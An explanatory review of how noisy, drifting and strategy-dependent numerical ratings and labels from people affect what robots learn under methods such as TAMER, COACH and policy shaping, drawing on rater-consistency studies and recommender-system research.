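# Noise in people's numerical feedback to robots and its effect on what the robots learn

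## What does a robot learn from a number given by a person?

Numerical feedback is a number that a person gives to a robot's action, movement or state so that the robot can learn from it. The number is called a rating when the person uses it to judge quality, such as 8 out of 10 for a smooth movement, and a label when the person uses it to describe how strongly a state shows some property, such as closeness to another object. Robot designers like this kind of teaching because it requires little skill from the teacher. Knox and Stone (2009) pointed out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a person who could never program a robot, or steer one with many joints by remote control, can often judge whether it did well.

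Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, describe people's numerical feedback as noisy, inconsistent over time and different from one person to the next. Designers of learning algorithms disagree about what the numbers mean, and how much this unreliability matters depends on which meaning they chose.

For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The person at the desk wants the arm to go around the laptop and scores its movements from 0 to 10. The scene comes from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) later tested a version in which the arm has to avoid the laptop only when the cup is open.

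### The teaching loop

The arm's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, which includes the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good a state, action or movement is for the person, and the robot tries to maximise this predicted value. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop that connects the two. The arm acts, and the person watches and responds. Software converts the response into a form that can update the reward model, an optimiser adjusts the policy to the updated model, and the arm acts again.

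The person's scores affect which actions the robot shows them next. Suppose the arm passes straight over the laptop and gets low scores. Knox and Stone explain that the predicted score for this action falls until another action has a higher prediction, and the arm then tries that one. If a good path gets an unfairly low score, the wrong prediction can therefore last, because the arm may stop taking that path and give the person no chance to score it again.

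The link is tighter still in the system that Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues built for a real robot arm in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023). Their software proposes a skill, such as picking up an object at a certain point, and draws it on a camera image. The trainer marks the proposal good or bad, and the arm carries it out only if the mark is good. Whichever mark the trainer gives, the software stores it with the proposal and uses the pair to refit a model of the trainer's feedback.

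A person scoring a moving robot also responds late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a score arrived. They programmed it to credit each score to the decision six steps earlier.

Some reward models predict a score directly from the raw state. Others build it from features. A feature is a function that gives one property of a state, and Bobu and colleagues scale it from 0 to 1. Their laptop feature is close to 1 when the arm's hand is above the laptop and falls to 0 at a horizontal distance of 30 centimetres. A reward can then be a weighted sum of features, for example

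$$R(s) = -3\,\phi_{\text{laptop}}(s) - 1\,\phi_{\text{tilt}}(s)$$

With these invented weights, the robot loses 3 points for holding an upright cup over the laptop and 1 point for tipping the cup fully somewhere harmless. In the variant with open and closed cups, the laptop feature would have to be 1 for an open cup and 0 for a closed one at the same position.

A robot cannot tell from a rating alone which feature earned it. Ngui and colleagues raise this problem for physical corrections, where a person who drags the arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture and its distance from the table edge. The same problem applies to a score of 3 out of 10. A label for a single feature avoids the ambiguity, but the person then has to assign a value to that feature.

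### What the number stands for

The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists interpreting human feedback among the field's main challenges, because the interpretation determines how the feedback changes the policy. Four interpretations are relevant here.

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), trains a model to predict a person's feedback. When the person gives a score $h$ for an action $a$ in a state $s$, the program computes the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$, where $\hat H$ is its current prediction, and adjusts the prediction to reduce that error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It does not add up later scores, on the grounds that an attentive trainer has already weighed the action's long-term effects. The predicted scores can be the wrong size without changing the robot's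 behaviour, as long as $\hat H$ ranks the available actions in each state in the same order as the person's own scores would.

TAMER's weak point is its assumption about how the trainer gives scores. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) considers a trainer who scores only the immediate reward of each step, and concludes that TAMER then learns a bad policy. A robot arm reaching around a laptop must briefly move away from its goal. A trainer who scores only progress gives that move a low score, so the arm goes straight across the keyboard.

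MacGlashan and colleagues doubted that people score an action without regard to what the learner usually does. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog with a slider from −50 to 50. Every dog took the same first step in its third run, but the dogs had behaved differently in the first two. The step's average score was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after middling behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The change of sign is clear enough, although individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 20, and the two negative averages did not differ reliably.

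Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats the number as an advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$\pi$ is the current policy, $Q$ is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, and $V$ is the total expected from following $\pi$ from the start. Say a close pass beside the laptop is worth 6 and a wide detour 8. While the arm usually makes the close pass, the detour has an advantage of +2. Once the arm usually takes the detour, the detour's advantage is 0 and the close pass's is −2. A trainer who stops praising the detour at that point still prefers it to the close pass. COACH makes an action more likely after a positive number and less likely after a negative one, so a scale from 0 to 10 would in practice need a point that counts as zero.

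Policy shaping discards the size of the number. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed to treat feedback as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action, which is correct with probability $C$. If an action has collected $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is optimal is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

A surplus of two labels gives 94 per cent confidence if the teacher is correct 80 per cent of the time, but a teacher who is correct 55 per cent of the time needs a surplus of fourteen to reach the same level. Griffith and colleagues refine the formula for the case in which only one action per state can be optimal, and multiply the result by what the robot has learned from its own experience. The formula depends on mistakes being independent of one another. If a person marks the same good path "wrong" every time,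 each repetition increases the program's confidence in the mistaken label.

Regression on labels is the most literal way to use the number. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) treat the person's label at a state as the true value of the property there and train a neural network to reproduce it. They suspected that people would struggle with continuous values, so they asked only for 0 or 1, from which a network can still learn to predict values in between. In the laptop experiments, where some features did require a continuous value, people gave a number from 0 to 10 because decimals are hard to supply.

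TAMER and COACH can in principle use scores of any size, but Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) observe in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* that researchers have mostly evaluated them with two or three possible values rather than a ten-point scale.

### What goes into a rating

A simple model helps to sort the ways in which a rating can go wrong. A rating is the person's scale applied to the true quality, plus an error:

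$$r = g_{p,t}(q) + e$$

The quality of the movement is $q$, the function $g_{p,t}$ is the scale that person $p$ uses at time $t$, and $e$ is the random error. The "true" quality is partly a simplifying assumption. Metz and colleagues caution that a true reward may not exist where people can judge a result only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. The scale may also be uneven. Yu and colleagues note that the step from 5 to 7 on a person's scale may feel different from the step from 3 to 5.

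Random error is the unpredictable variation in a person's ratings of the same thing. For example, a person might give a robot arm's path a 7, then give it a 6 when the arm repeats the path exactly. Random error averages to zero, so the mean of nine independent ratings has a third of the random error of a single rating. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people gave a clip the same score on both viewings only about a quarter of the time, though part of the mismatch came from a general shift in scores between the viewings.

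Drift is a change over time in how a person uses the scale. After watching a robot pass cleanly round a laptop twenty times, a person might expect more and give a 6 to a path they gave an 8 at the start. Knox and Stone conjectured that trainers raise their standards in this way but did not test it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) hints at something similar. Participants gave the first robot they met an average of 3.86 and the second 3.35, perhaps because the first encounter had become their baseline. The researchers reported this as a possible confounding factor, and the scores were for whole robots, so it is weak evidence about how people score movements.

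People use the same rating scale differently. Two colleagues might agree that a robot arm's path was decent, but one rates it 8 and the other 6.

A feedback strategy is the rule by which a person turns what they see into a score, and it affects $q$ before the person applies any scale. Suppose the arm keeps well clear of the laptop but puts the cup down in the wrong place. One person might give it a 6 for the safe route, while another gives it a 1 because the coffee is out of reach. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), found such differences among 36 people who scored the same failures of a card-playing robot. Two people with different strategies can rank the same pair of movements in opposite orders, in which case converting one person's scale to the other's won't reconcile their scores.

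Drift, scale differences and strategies produce systematic error, which does not average out when the same person gives more ratings under the same conditions.

### The same slip under different readings

The harm that an error does depends on which reading the learner adopts. Suppose the person means 7 and enters 4.

| Reading | What the 4 stands for | What the slip does |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The score to expect for this action | The prediction drops; the arm changes course only if another action now has a higher prediction |
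| COACH, with 5 as zero | An action worse than the arm's habit | The action becomes less likely, where a 7 would have made it more likely |
| Policy shaping, with 5 as the cut | A wrong action | A "right" label becomes a "wrong" one |
| Regression on labels | A property with the value 0.4 | The feature model moves towards 0.4 where the truth is 0.7 |

If the person means 9 and enters 6, policy shaping is unaffected, because both numbers count as "right". COACH still strengthens the action, but by less. The label for the feature is again off by 0.3, and TAMER may switch to an action with a predicted score of 7. A strict teacher who takes two points off every score doesn't change how TAMER ranks actions, as long as nobody else is teaching, but does lower feature labels by 0.2.

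MacGlashan and colleagues produced the TAMER failure on their wheeled robot. They trained it to stay put when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed. They then gave it one reward for staying, weaker than the earlier burst, and it drove forward because the small reward had pulled the prediction for "stay" below the prediction for "forward". Under COACH, any reward for staying strengthens staying. The researchers constructed this case and one of them was the trainer, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. It also shows that a fading reward may introduce error under one algorithm but be ordinary information under another.

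Griffith and colleagues compared ways of interpreting feedback, using a simulated teacher whose labels were correct only 55 per cent of the time. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result with no teacher and 1 is the best possible. In a small version of Pac-Man, their own method scored −0.01, so the poor teaching did almost no harm. Converting the same kind of labels into extra reward scored −0.47, and a method that sometimes handed control to the action with the best feedback scored −2.87. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, which was given the teacher's true reliability, $C$, while the others kept settings chosen for perfect labels. With a human teacher, $C$ is not known in advance. When the simulated teacher's labels were 80 per cent correct and came after half of the actions, one of the rival methods did better in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 against 0.13.

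## How consistent are the numbers people give?

Griffith and colleagues could set how often their simulated teacher was wrong. With human teachers, researchers have to measure this, and a simple way is to show a person the same robot movement twice and compare the two answers. Yu and colleagues did this with 90 people and, as far as they knew, were the first to measure how scores and good-or-bad judgements of a robot change from one showing to the next.

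### One hundred clips, shown twice

Yu and colleagues gave a humanoid robot with a seven-jointed arm an easy task, so that confusion about the goal would not add to the noise. The robot had to move its gripper to a green button and press it. Each action moved the gripper left, right, forward, backward or down by about 4 to 5 centimetres. The researchers filmed the robot following a half-trained policy, so that it made mistakes, and cut the film into 100 three-second clips, each showing one action. The clips covered six attempts, three of which succeeded.

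They recruited 90 participants through Mechanical Turk. After each clip, 45 clicked "good" or "bad" and the other 45 chose a number from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers, because these would have nudged people to sort the clips into good and bad, giving the scores an unfair advantage. After 100 clips, the same clips played again in the same order without warning. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. Both groups took just under half an hour on average, and the scorers took only 34 seconds longer.

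Yu and colleagues had people rate the same clips twice. People who judged the clips good or bad gave the same answer both times on 76.3 per cent of clips, while people who gave scores did so on only 25.2 per cent. The two scores were within one point of each other on 58.2 per cent of clips and within two points on 77.7 per cent. The two-point figure was not significantly different from the figure for good-or-bad judgements (p = 0.775).

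The remaining 22.3 per cent of repeated scores differed from the first by at least three points. Even if all of these differed by exactly three points, the root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared difference) across all repeated scores would be about 1.8 points. Each difference contains the errors of two scores. If those errors are independent and equally large, a single score is typically off by at least 1.8 divided by √2, or about one and a quarter points. A movement that deserves a 7 by the person's own standards can therefore easily get a 6 or an 8, and occasionally a 4.

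The binary answers translate into the reliability $C$ that policy shaping needs. A person who gives the right label with probability $C$, independently each time, agrees with themselves with probability

$$C^2 + (1-C)^2$$

An agreement of 76.3 per cent gives a $C$ of about 0.86, far above the 0.55 that Griffith and colleagues used in their hardest test. This estimate is optimistic because a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) gives the same warning about a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model judged 50 research papers twice and was more self-consistent than the human annotators, but it may have repeated the same bias.

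### How much agreement would guessing produce?

A tolerance of two points is generous on a scale with eleven values. Someone who clicks at random matches their own binary answers half of the time. For scores, there are 121 equally likely pairs of answers, of which 11 are identical, 31 are at most one point apart and 49 are at most two points apart. The table shows these chance figures beside the results. Its last column assumes that guessers lean towards favourable answers, calling 80 per cent of clips good or spreading their scores evenly from 5 to 10.

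| What counts as agreement | Observed | Chance, all answers equally likely | Chance, favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same binary answer | 76.3% | 50% | 68% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Scores within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| Scores within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 66.7% |

If all answers are equally likely, agreement to within two points covers 63 per cent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and agreement on the binary answers covers 53 per cent. With favourable answers, the figures drop to 33 and 26 per cent. People are therefore more consistent than chance would predict, but how much more depends heavily on how they spread their answers. Yu and colleagues report that some people preferred high scores and that most people's averages were balanced. But a balanced average doesn't show that a person used a wide range of scores, because someone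 who gives only 4s, 5s and 6s can have one too, and that person will always agree with themselves to within two points.

The choice of tolerance is a bigger problem than chance. Agreement can only rise as the tolerance widens, and it is complete at ten points, so some tolerance will always bring the scores level with the binary answers. A two-point tolerance also has no special meaning for a learning algorithm. An algorithm that splits the scale at 5 treats a 4 and a 6 as opposite judgements, although they count as agreement here, and treats a 0 and a 4 as the same judgement, although they count as a mismatch. A more direct test would split each person's scores into good and bad and count how often the two halves match, but Yu and colleagues do not report this figure.

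### The scale moves within half an hour

Both random error and drift lower exact agreement. A person who adds one point to every score on the second showing has an exact agreement of zero, even though they rank the clips in the same order.

Yu and colleagues checked for drift by comparing each person's average over the first 100 clips with their average over the second 100. They counted a shift when a scorer's average changed by more than 0.5 points, or when the share of "good" answers from someone giving binary answers changed by more than 5 percentage points. Of the 45 scorers, 41 shifted, 25 of them upwards. Of the 45 people who gave binary answers, 33 shifted, 23 of them upwards.

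Chance explains some of the binary shifts. If about 24 per cent of a person's answers flip in random directions, the total will pass the 5-point mark in roughly a quarter of people. Random error has much less effect on an average of 100 scores. If the difference between a first and a second score has a standard deviation of 2 points, random error will move the average by more than 0.5 points in only about 1 person in 100. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it will do so in about 1 in 10. Since 41 of the 45 scorers passed the 0.5-point mark, most of them must have changed how they used the scale.

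The researchers also ran a stricter check on each person, a Wilcoxon rank-sum test of whether one set of answers tends to be higher than another. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 15 of the 45 people in the binary group and 27 of the 45 scorers had given significantly different feedback in the two showings. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives p of about 0.01, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

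However, part of that gap may come from the answer format. A person who comes to think slightly better of the robot may change many 6s to 7s while still clicking "good" on the same clips. The scores then show a change of opinion that the binary answers miss. This helps an algorithm that needs a fixed standard, but only as long as the change doesn't switch any clips between "good" and "bad".

The 90 participants also differed from one another. On average, a scorer's answers differed significantly from those of 37 of the 44 other scorers (84.4 per cent). In the binary group the figure was about 26 of 44 (58.1 per cent), but again the finer scale makes a difference easier to detect. All the participants watched the same clips, so the robot's behaviour cannot explain the differences. The test compares whole sets of answers, so it does not show whether two people disagreed about which clips were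 good or only about how high to score them.

### Do inconsistent scores teach less?

A robot could still learn as much from inconsistent scores as from steadier binary answers if the scores carried more information. Yu and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of feedback with the quantities that learning algorithms estimate. They calculated the value of each action from the rewards they had programmed for the task, such as 10 points for pressing the button and a small penalty for moving away from it. They expressed this value as an advantage for COACH, a normalised action value for TAMER, and a ranking of the available actions for policy shaping. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the feedback and each of these measures.

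They had predicted that scores would correlate less well than binary answers, but found no significant difference for the advantage (p = 0.81), the action value (p = 0.97) or the ranking (p = 0.75).

A p-value of 0.97 means that if the two kinds of feedback were equally good, chance would very often produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It doesn't prove that they are equally good, because chance can also hide a true difference. If scores were truly worse by 0.3 standard deviations of the correlations across people, a test of this sort with 45 people in each group would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

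To show that two things are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A rough calculation from the sample size and p-values suggests that the 95 per cent intervals here extend 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations from zero. This is good evidence against a large disadvantage for scores, but they could still have a moderate disadvantage or a moderate advantage.

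Cutting a bell-shaped quantity into a high half and a low half lowers its correlation with other quantities by about a fifth, because the differences within each half disappear. Scores that were as accurate as the binary answers should therefore have correlated better with the learning targets. Either the finer distinctions were largely noise, or the study was too small to detect their value. Yu and colleagues consider scores a promising signal once their filter, STEADY, has dealt with the noise.

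The programmed rewards are also only one standard of good feedback. If a participant marked down a jerky but successful approach, their scores would have correlated less well with the programmed rewards but might still have given the robot accurate information about what people like. Participants also watched recordings, so they didn't see the robot respond to their scores, as a real trainer would.

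### The limits of absolute judgement

Psychologists have long known that people struggle to place things on a scale when they judge them one at a time. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), George Miller reviewed experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to name it by its number. They did not confuse two or three tones, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Miller measured their performance in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits about the pitch, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. The average across the simple sensations he surveyed, such as loudness and saltiness, was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

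A choice among eleven equally likely numbers carries about 3.5 bits of information. If scoring a robot's movement is at all like naming a tone, people cannot use every number from 0 to 10 reliably, and frequent one-point mismatches are unsurprising. Someone who can tell only six levels of quality apart still loses nothing by having eleven numbers to choose from, but their exact agreement will fall because several numbers fit the same impression. An exact agreement of 25 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how much a robot can learn from a set of scores.

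The comparison with tones is limited because a movement has no correct score, while every tone in these experiments had a correct number. Movements also differ in many ways at once, such as speed, direction and distance from the button. Miller found that people can tell more things apart when they differ in several respects, but a rater has to combine all those respects into one number.

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), by Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater, proposed an explanation for the limit. In their model, people have no lasting internal scale for such tasks. A listener works out each answer from the difference between the current tone and the one before it, and from the previous correct answer, which the experimenter has just revealed. A person who scores a robot is never told a correct answer. If people score movements in a similar way, they can rely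 only on their own previous score, and an error in that score can carry over into the next.

Such an effect could have inflated the self-agreement that Yu and colleagues measured, because they repeated the clips in the same order. Every clip except the first followed the same clip as before. If a clumsy movement made the next one look better, it did so on both showings, and the distorted scores counted as agreement. People might match their earlier scores less often if the clips came back in a different order, as they would when a learning robot chooses its own actions.

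### What happens when people rate films and texts twice?

Designers of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have more experience of asking people for the same rating twice. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), people rated the same films repeatedly on a five-star scale, and their ratings differed by a root-mean-square of 0.56 to 0.82 stars, or 14 to 20 per cent of the range from one star to five. For the robot clips, the minimum of 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10 is 18 per cent of the range. People seem to be at least about as inconsistent when rating a robot pressing a button as when rating films, even though the robot's task was simple and they saw the clips again within half an hour.

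Some people are more consistent than others. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked people to rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35 per cent gave the same answer every time. About half gave two different answers, and 15 per cent gave three or more.

The "magic barrier" in their title is the point beyond which a program cannot predict a person's ratings any better, because the ratings themselves vary. Bellogín, Said and de Vries, in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, trace the idea to Hill and colleagues, who argued that no system could ever predict noisy ratings perfectly. Herlocker and colleagues later gave the limit its name. If each rating is the person's average opinion of an item plus a random error, the best possible program predicts the average, and its remaining error is the standard deviation of the random part. To estimate it, Bellogín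 and colleagues use

$$\hat B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(u,i)\in X}\big(r(u,i)-o(u,i)\big)^2}$$

Here $r(u,i)$ is user $u$'s first rating of film $i$, $o(u,i)$ is that user's later opinion of it, and $X$ is the set of user-film pairs for which both exist. The data came from 306 users of the website Moviepilot, who gave 6,299 second opinions on films they had already rated. The formula uses the full difference between the two ratings, so it overstates the barrier by a factor of √2 if both are equally noisy.

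The same barrier applies to a robot's reward model when its designers test it against single ratings. Even a model that predicted a person's average score for every movement exactly would typically miss the individual scores by one and a quarter points, the error derived above. Designers can then easily mistake luck for progress. Jasberg and Sizov compared three recommenders on repeated ratings of the same items by the same users, and the ranking of the three changed between rounds. One recommender was by construction the best possible predictor, yet another beat it in some rounds.

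Bellogín and colleagues also tried to identify inconsistent users without asking them to rate anything twice. They measured how widely each user's ratings varied among similar films, such as those sharing a genre or emotional keywords. Users with more variation tended to have a higher barrier, with a rank correlation of up to 0.46. The spread of all a user's ratings, regardless of the kind of film, still gave a correlation of 0.43. This may be because people who use more of the scale have more room to contradict themselves. A user who gives every film an 8 is perfectly consistent, but their ratings don't show which films they prefer. A robot designer who discarded the least consistent teachers might therefore lose some of the people who make the most distinctions.

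The measured consistency of people's ratings depends on the scale and the task, as repeated judgements of texts show. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. Their ratings were far more consistent than random answers, which would match exactly 20 per cent of the time and fall within one point 52 per cent of the time.

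In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave the same answer to a repeated question 82 per cent of the time on average. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.69. Both results rest on few repetitions, the second on only five repeated questions, and reading a text at leisure is different from scoring a three-second clip.

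*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that two annotators scored how subjective a set of texts was and later rescored some of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first ones. The rescored texts included some on which the two annotators' first scores had differed by more than 50 points. Gaps that large tend to shrink on a second attempt, so part of the improvement in agreement would probably have happened anyway. But random error alone would not explain why the annotators' second scores were closer to each other's than to their own first scores, so something else must have changed between the two rounds.

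People may be more consistent in how they rank things than in the exact values they give. In *From Citations to Contributions*, human annotators twice assessed how much each section of a research paper contributed to it. Their rankings of the sections were highly stable, and the variation between the two rounds was mainly a reason to distrust the exact weights.

### Where does the claim that people cannot quantify preferences come from?

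Some robotics researchers rejected numerical labels before anyone had measured their consistency. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) argues against asking a person to state the value of a feature at many states. The robot would need too many labels, and people are "notoriously unreliable at quantifying their preferences with any degree of precision", so the labels might produce "arbitrarily noisy regressions". The paper cites Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier for the second reason.

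*Elicitation of Factored Utilities* (2008) reviews ways software can find out what a person wants by asking questions. The aim is to measure utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, which must also reflect the risks they would accept. A classic way to measure it is the standard gamble. For a robot arm that carries coffee, the question might be: "You can have a slow delivery for certain, or a gamble between a perfect delivery and coffee on your laptop. At what probability of a perfect delivery would you find the two options equally good?" Most people would struggle to say whether their answer was 95 or 99 per cent, although the two imply very different views of a spill. Researchers, including Braziunas and Boutilier, therefore look for easier questions, such as whether the person would take the gamble at a stated probability.

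The overview supports the modest claim that exact utilities are hard to obtain and that software should avoid relying on them. It does not measure how much people's numbers vary when they answer the same question twice, or whether the errors average out. It also does not cover robots' movements, and giving a score from 0 to 10 requires much less precision than answering a standard gamble.

The citation is even weaker as an argument against feature labels. A person who says how close a gripper is to a laptop is estimating a distance, which they can do without having any preference about it. Bobu and colleagues may be right that such labels are noisy, but the evidence has to come from research on perception. The nearest case in Miller's review is judging the position of a pointer on a line, where people's answers carried about 3.25 bits of information. That is enough to distinguish nine or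 ten positions, nearly the eleven needed for a label from 0 to 10. A gripper moving in three dimensions above a cluttered desk is harder to judge than a pointer, and people may do worse with properties that have no visible length, such as how carefully a robot holds a cup.

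## Which errors in people's ratings are systematic?

Asking a person for more ratings removes only part of their error. Suppose their scores for one movement vary around their own average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that average lies $b$ points away from the score the robot should learn. If the random errors are independent, the mean of $n$ scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

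If $\sigma$ is 1.25 points, the rough minimum for the button-pressing clips, and $b$ is 1 point, a single score is typically off by 1.6 points and the mean of 25 scores by 1.03. Collecting more scores will not bring the typical error below 1 point.

Averaging ratings from more people helps when their biases differ, because a strict rater and a generous one partly cancel out. It doesn't correct a bias they all share, and a household robot may have only one person to ask. An average is also hard to interpret when the raters scored different things.

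### Partial credit in a card game

Georgiou and colleagues chose the card game Set for their experiment because a teacher can sensibly score a failure in several ways. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and each property has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every property, they are all alike or all different. Each board had twelve cards and exactly one set.

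A wrong selection can still include one or two cards from the solution, and it may satisfy the rule for up to three of the four properties. Georgiou and colleagues called the number of correct cards $c$ and the number of satisfied properties $f$. They scripted the robot's attempts so that $c$ and $f$ could change separately.

Each of the 36 participants tried to solve a board, saw the solution, and then watched a mobile robot with a pointer attempt the same board until it found the set. They scored every selection from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The researchers said that the scores would help the robot learn later, but did not say how to give partial credit. Each person gave 34 scores over eight boards. Scores averaged 9.87 (SD 0.58) for successes and 4.20 (SD 2.36) for failures.

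For each person, the researchers then fitted the equation

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\,c + \beta_f\,f$$

The equation accounted for an average of 84% of the variation in each person's scores (R² = 0.84), with individual R² values from 0.61 to 0.98. Only the weight on correct cards was statistically significant for nine people, only the weight on satisfied properties was significant for seven, and both were significant for 20. In interviews afterwards, people described their scoring in ways that matched these results.

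On one board, the robot's three failed attempts had two, one and then no correct cards, while the number of satisfied properties rose from one to two to three. The robot seemed to get worse to someone who counted correct cards but to improve to someone who counted properties. Averaging their scores would hide this disagreement, and collecting more scores from either person would only confirm that person's ordering.

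The R² of 0.84 somewhat overstates how well the equations describe partial credit, because the large gap between scores for successes and failures alone accounts for more than half of the variation in the pooled scores. The groups of nine, seven and 20 people are also less distinct than they appear, because a weight that misses statistical significance may be small rather than zero.

Georgiou and colleagues also checked whether people scored the robot more leniently on boards they had found hard themselves. The correlation between a person's difficulty rating and their scores for the robot was only 0.01, so participants' own difficulty with a board seems to have had little influence on their scores.

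### Consistent labels that teach badly

A neural network needs far more scores than a person can give in an hour, so Georgiou and colleagues used the 36 fitted equations in place of the participants to score 10 million simulated boards, each reduced to eight cards. They trained a separate network on the scores from each person's equation. Each network learned to predict the score from only the cards and the selection, without $c$ or $f$. They then tested each network on 1,000 new boards by checking whether the selection with the highest predicted score was the set.

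The networks found the set on 62.9 per cent of the boards on average, with individual scores ranging from 3.2 to 100 per cent. Guessing among the 56 possible selections would be right 1.8 per cent of the time. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so large that at least half of the networks must have scored below 20 or above 80 per cent.

These training labels contained no random error, because an equation gives the same selection the same score every time. Carelessness, tiredness and changes of mind therefore cannot explain why some networks failed. The networks differed because the people behind the equations gave partial credit differently.

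Yet none of these strategies has to lead to a wrong answer. Only the correct set has three correct cards and four satisfied properties, so any equation with at least one positive weight and no negative ones gives it the highest score. A network that reproduced such labels perfectly would solve every board. The failing networks must therefore have had trouble learning their labels, and the rules of Set suggest why. A network can count satisfied properties by looking only at the three selected cards, but it has to solve the board to count correct cards. Participants could count correct cards easily because the software had highlighted the solution for them.

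Networks trained by people familiar with machine learning, AI or Set did not do significantly better than the others (p = 0.13, 0.25 and 0.27, respectively). But each familiar group had only 12 or 13 people, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage.

The range from 3 to 100 per cent applies to one game and one network design. Georgiou and colleagues chose Set because it permits different strategies, and they acknowledge that its details may not carry over to other tasks. A program that received $c$ and $f$ as features could learn any of the equations from a few scores. The equations also simplify how participants scored. Many people gave a success close to 10 and a near miss much less, but a straight-line equation spreads that jump over the steps leading up to the success. Networks trained on real scores might therefore have recognised the solution more easily.

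The same difficulty could still arise in other tasks where the teacher can see something the robot cannot. For example, a person might score a robot arm that carries coffee by how close it brings the cup to their favourite spot on the desk. If the arm has no information about that spot, even perfectly consistent scores will be hard to learn from.

### Praise and hints

Teachers may also share a tendency, in which case adding more teachers does not help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people were asked to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could use the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1 at any time. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive.

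Most people already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so her progress does not explain the excess of praise. Some participants said they believed she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

A uniform bonus for every action is as harmless to TAMER as a uniform penalty, but it can mislead an algorithm that adds up rewards over time. If people praise a robot both for picking up a spoon and for putting it down, the robot can keep collecting reward by repeating the two actions. MacGlashan and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle and note that earlier researchers often ran into it when they treated human feedback as a reward to maximise.

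People do not always lean toward praise. Participants in the Set experiment gave failures an average of 4.20, well below the midpoint of their scale. They were scoring finished attempts with a clear right answer, while Sophie's teachers were encouraging a beginner through a long task, so the bias may depend on the situation.

Sophie's teachers also used rewards to tell her what to do next. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and the instructions described these rewards as feedback. For eight teachers, however, fewer than half of these rewards were for the object that Sophie had just used. Fifteen of the 18 teachers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, although this state brought Sophie no closer to making a cake. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these teachers were trying to direct her attention to it.

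Sophie's learning algorithm applied every reward to what had already happened, even when the teacher meant it as a hint about what to do next. If she had just put down the eggs when a teacher praised the bowl, the praise made her more likely to put down the eggs again, and repeating the hint would reinforce the wrong behavior.

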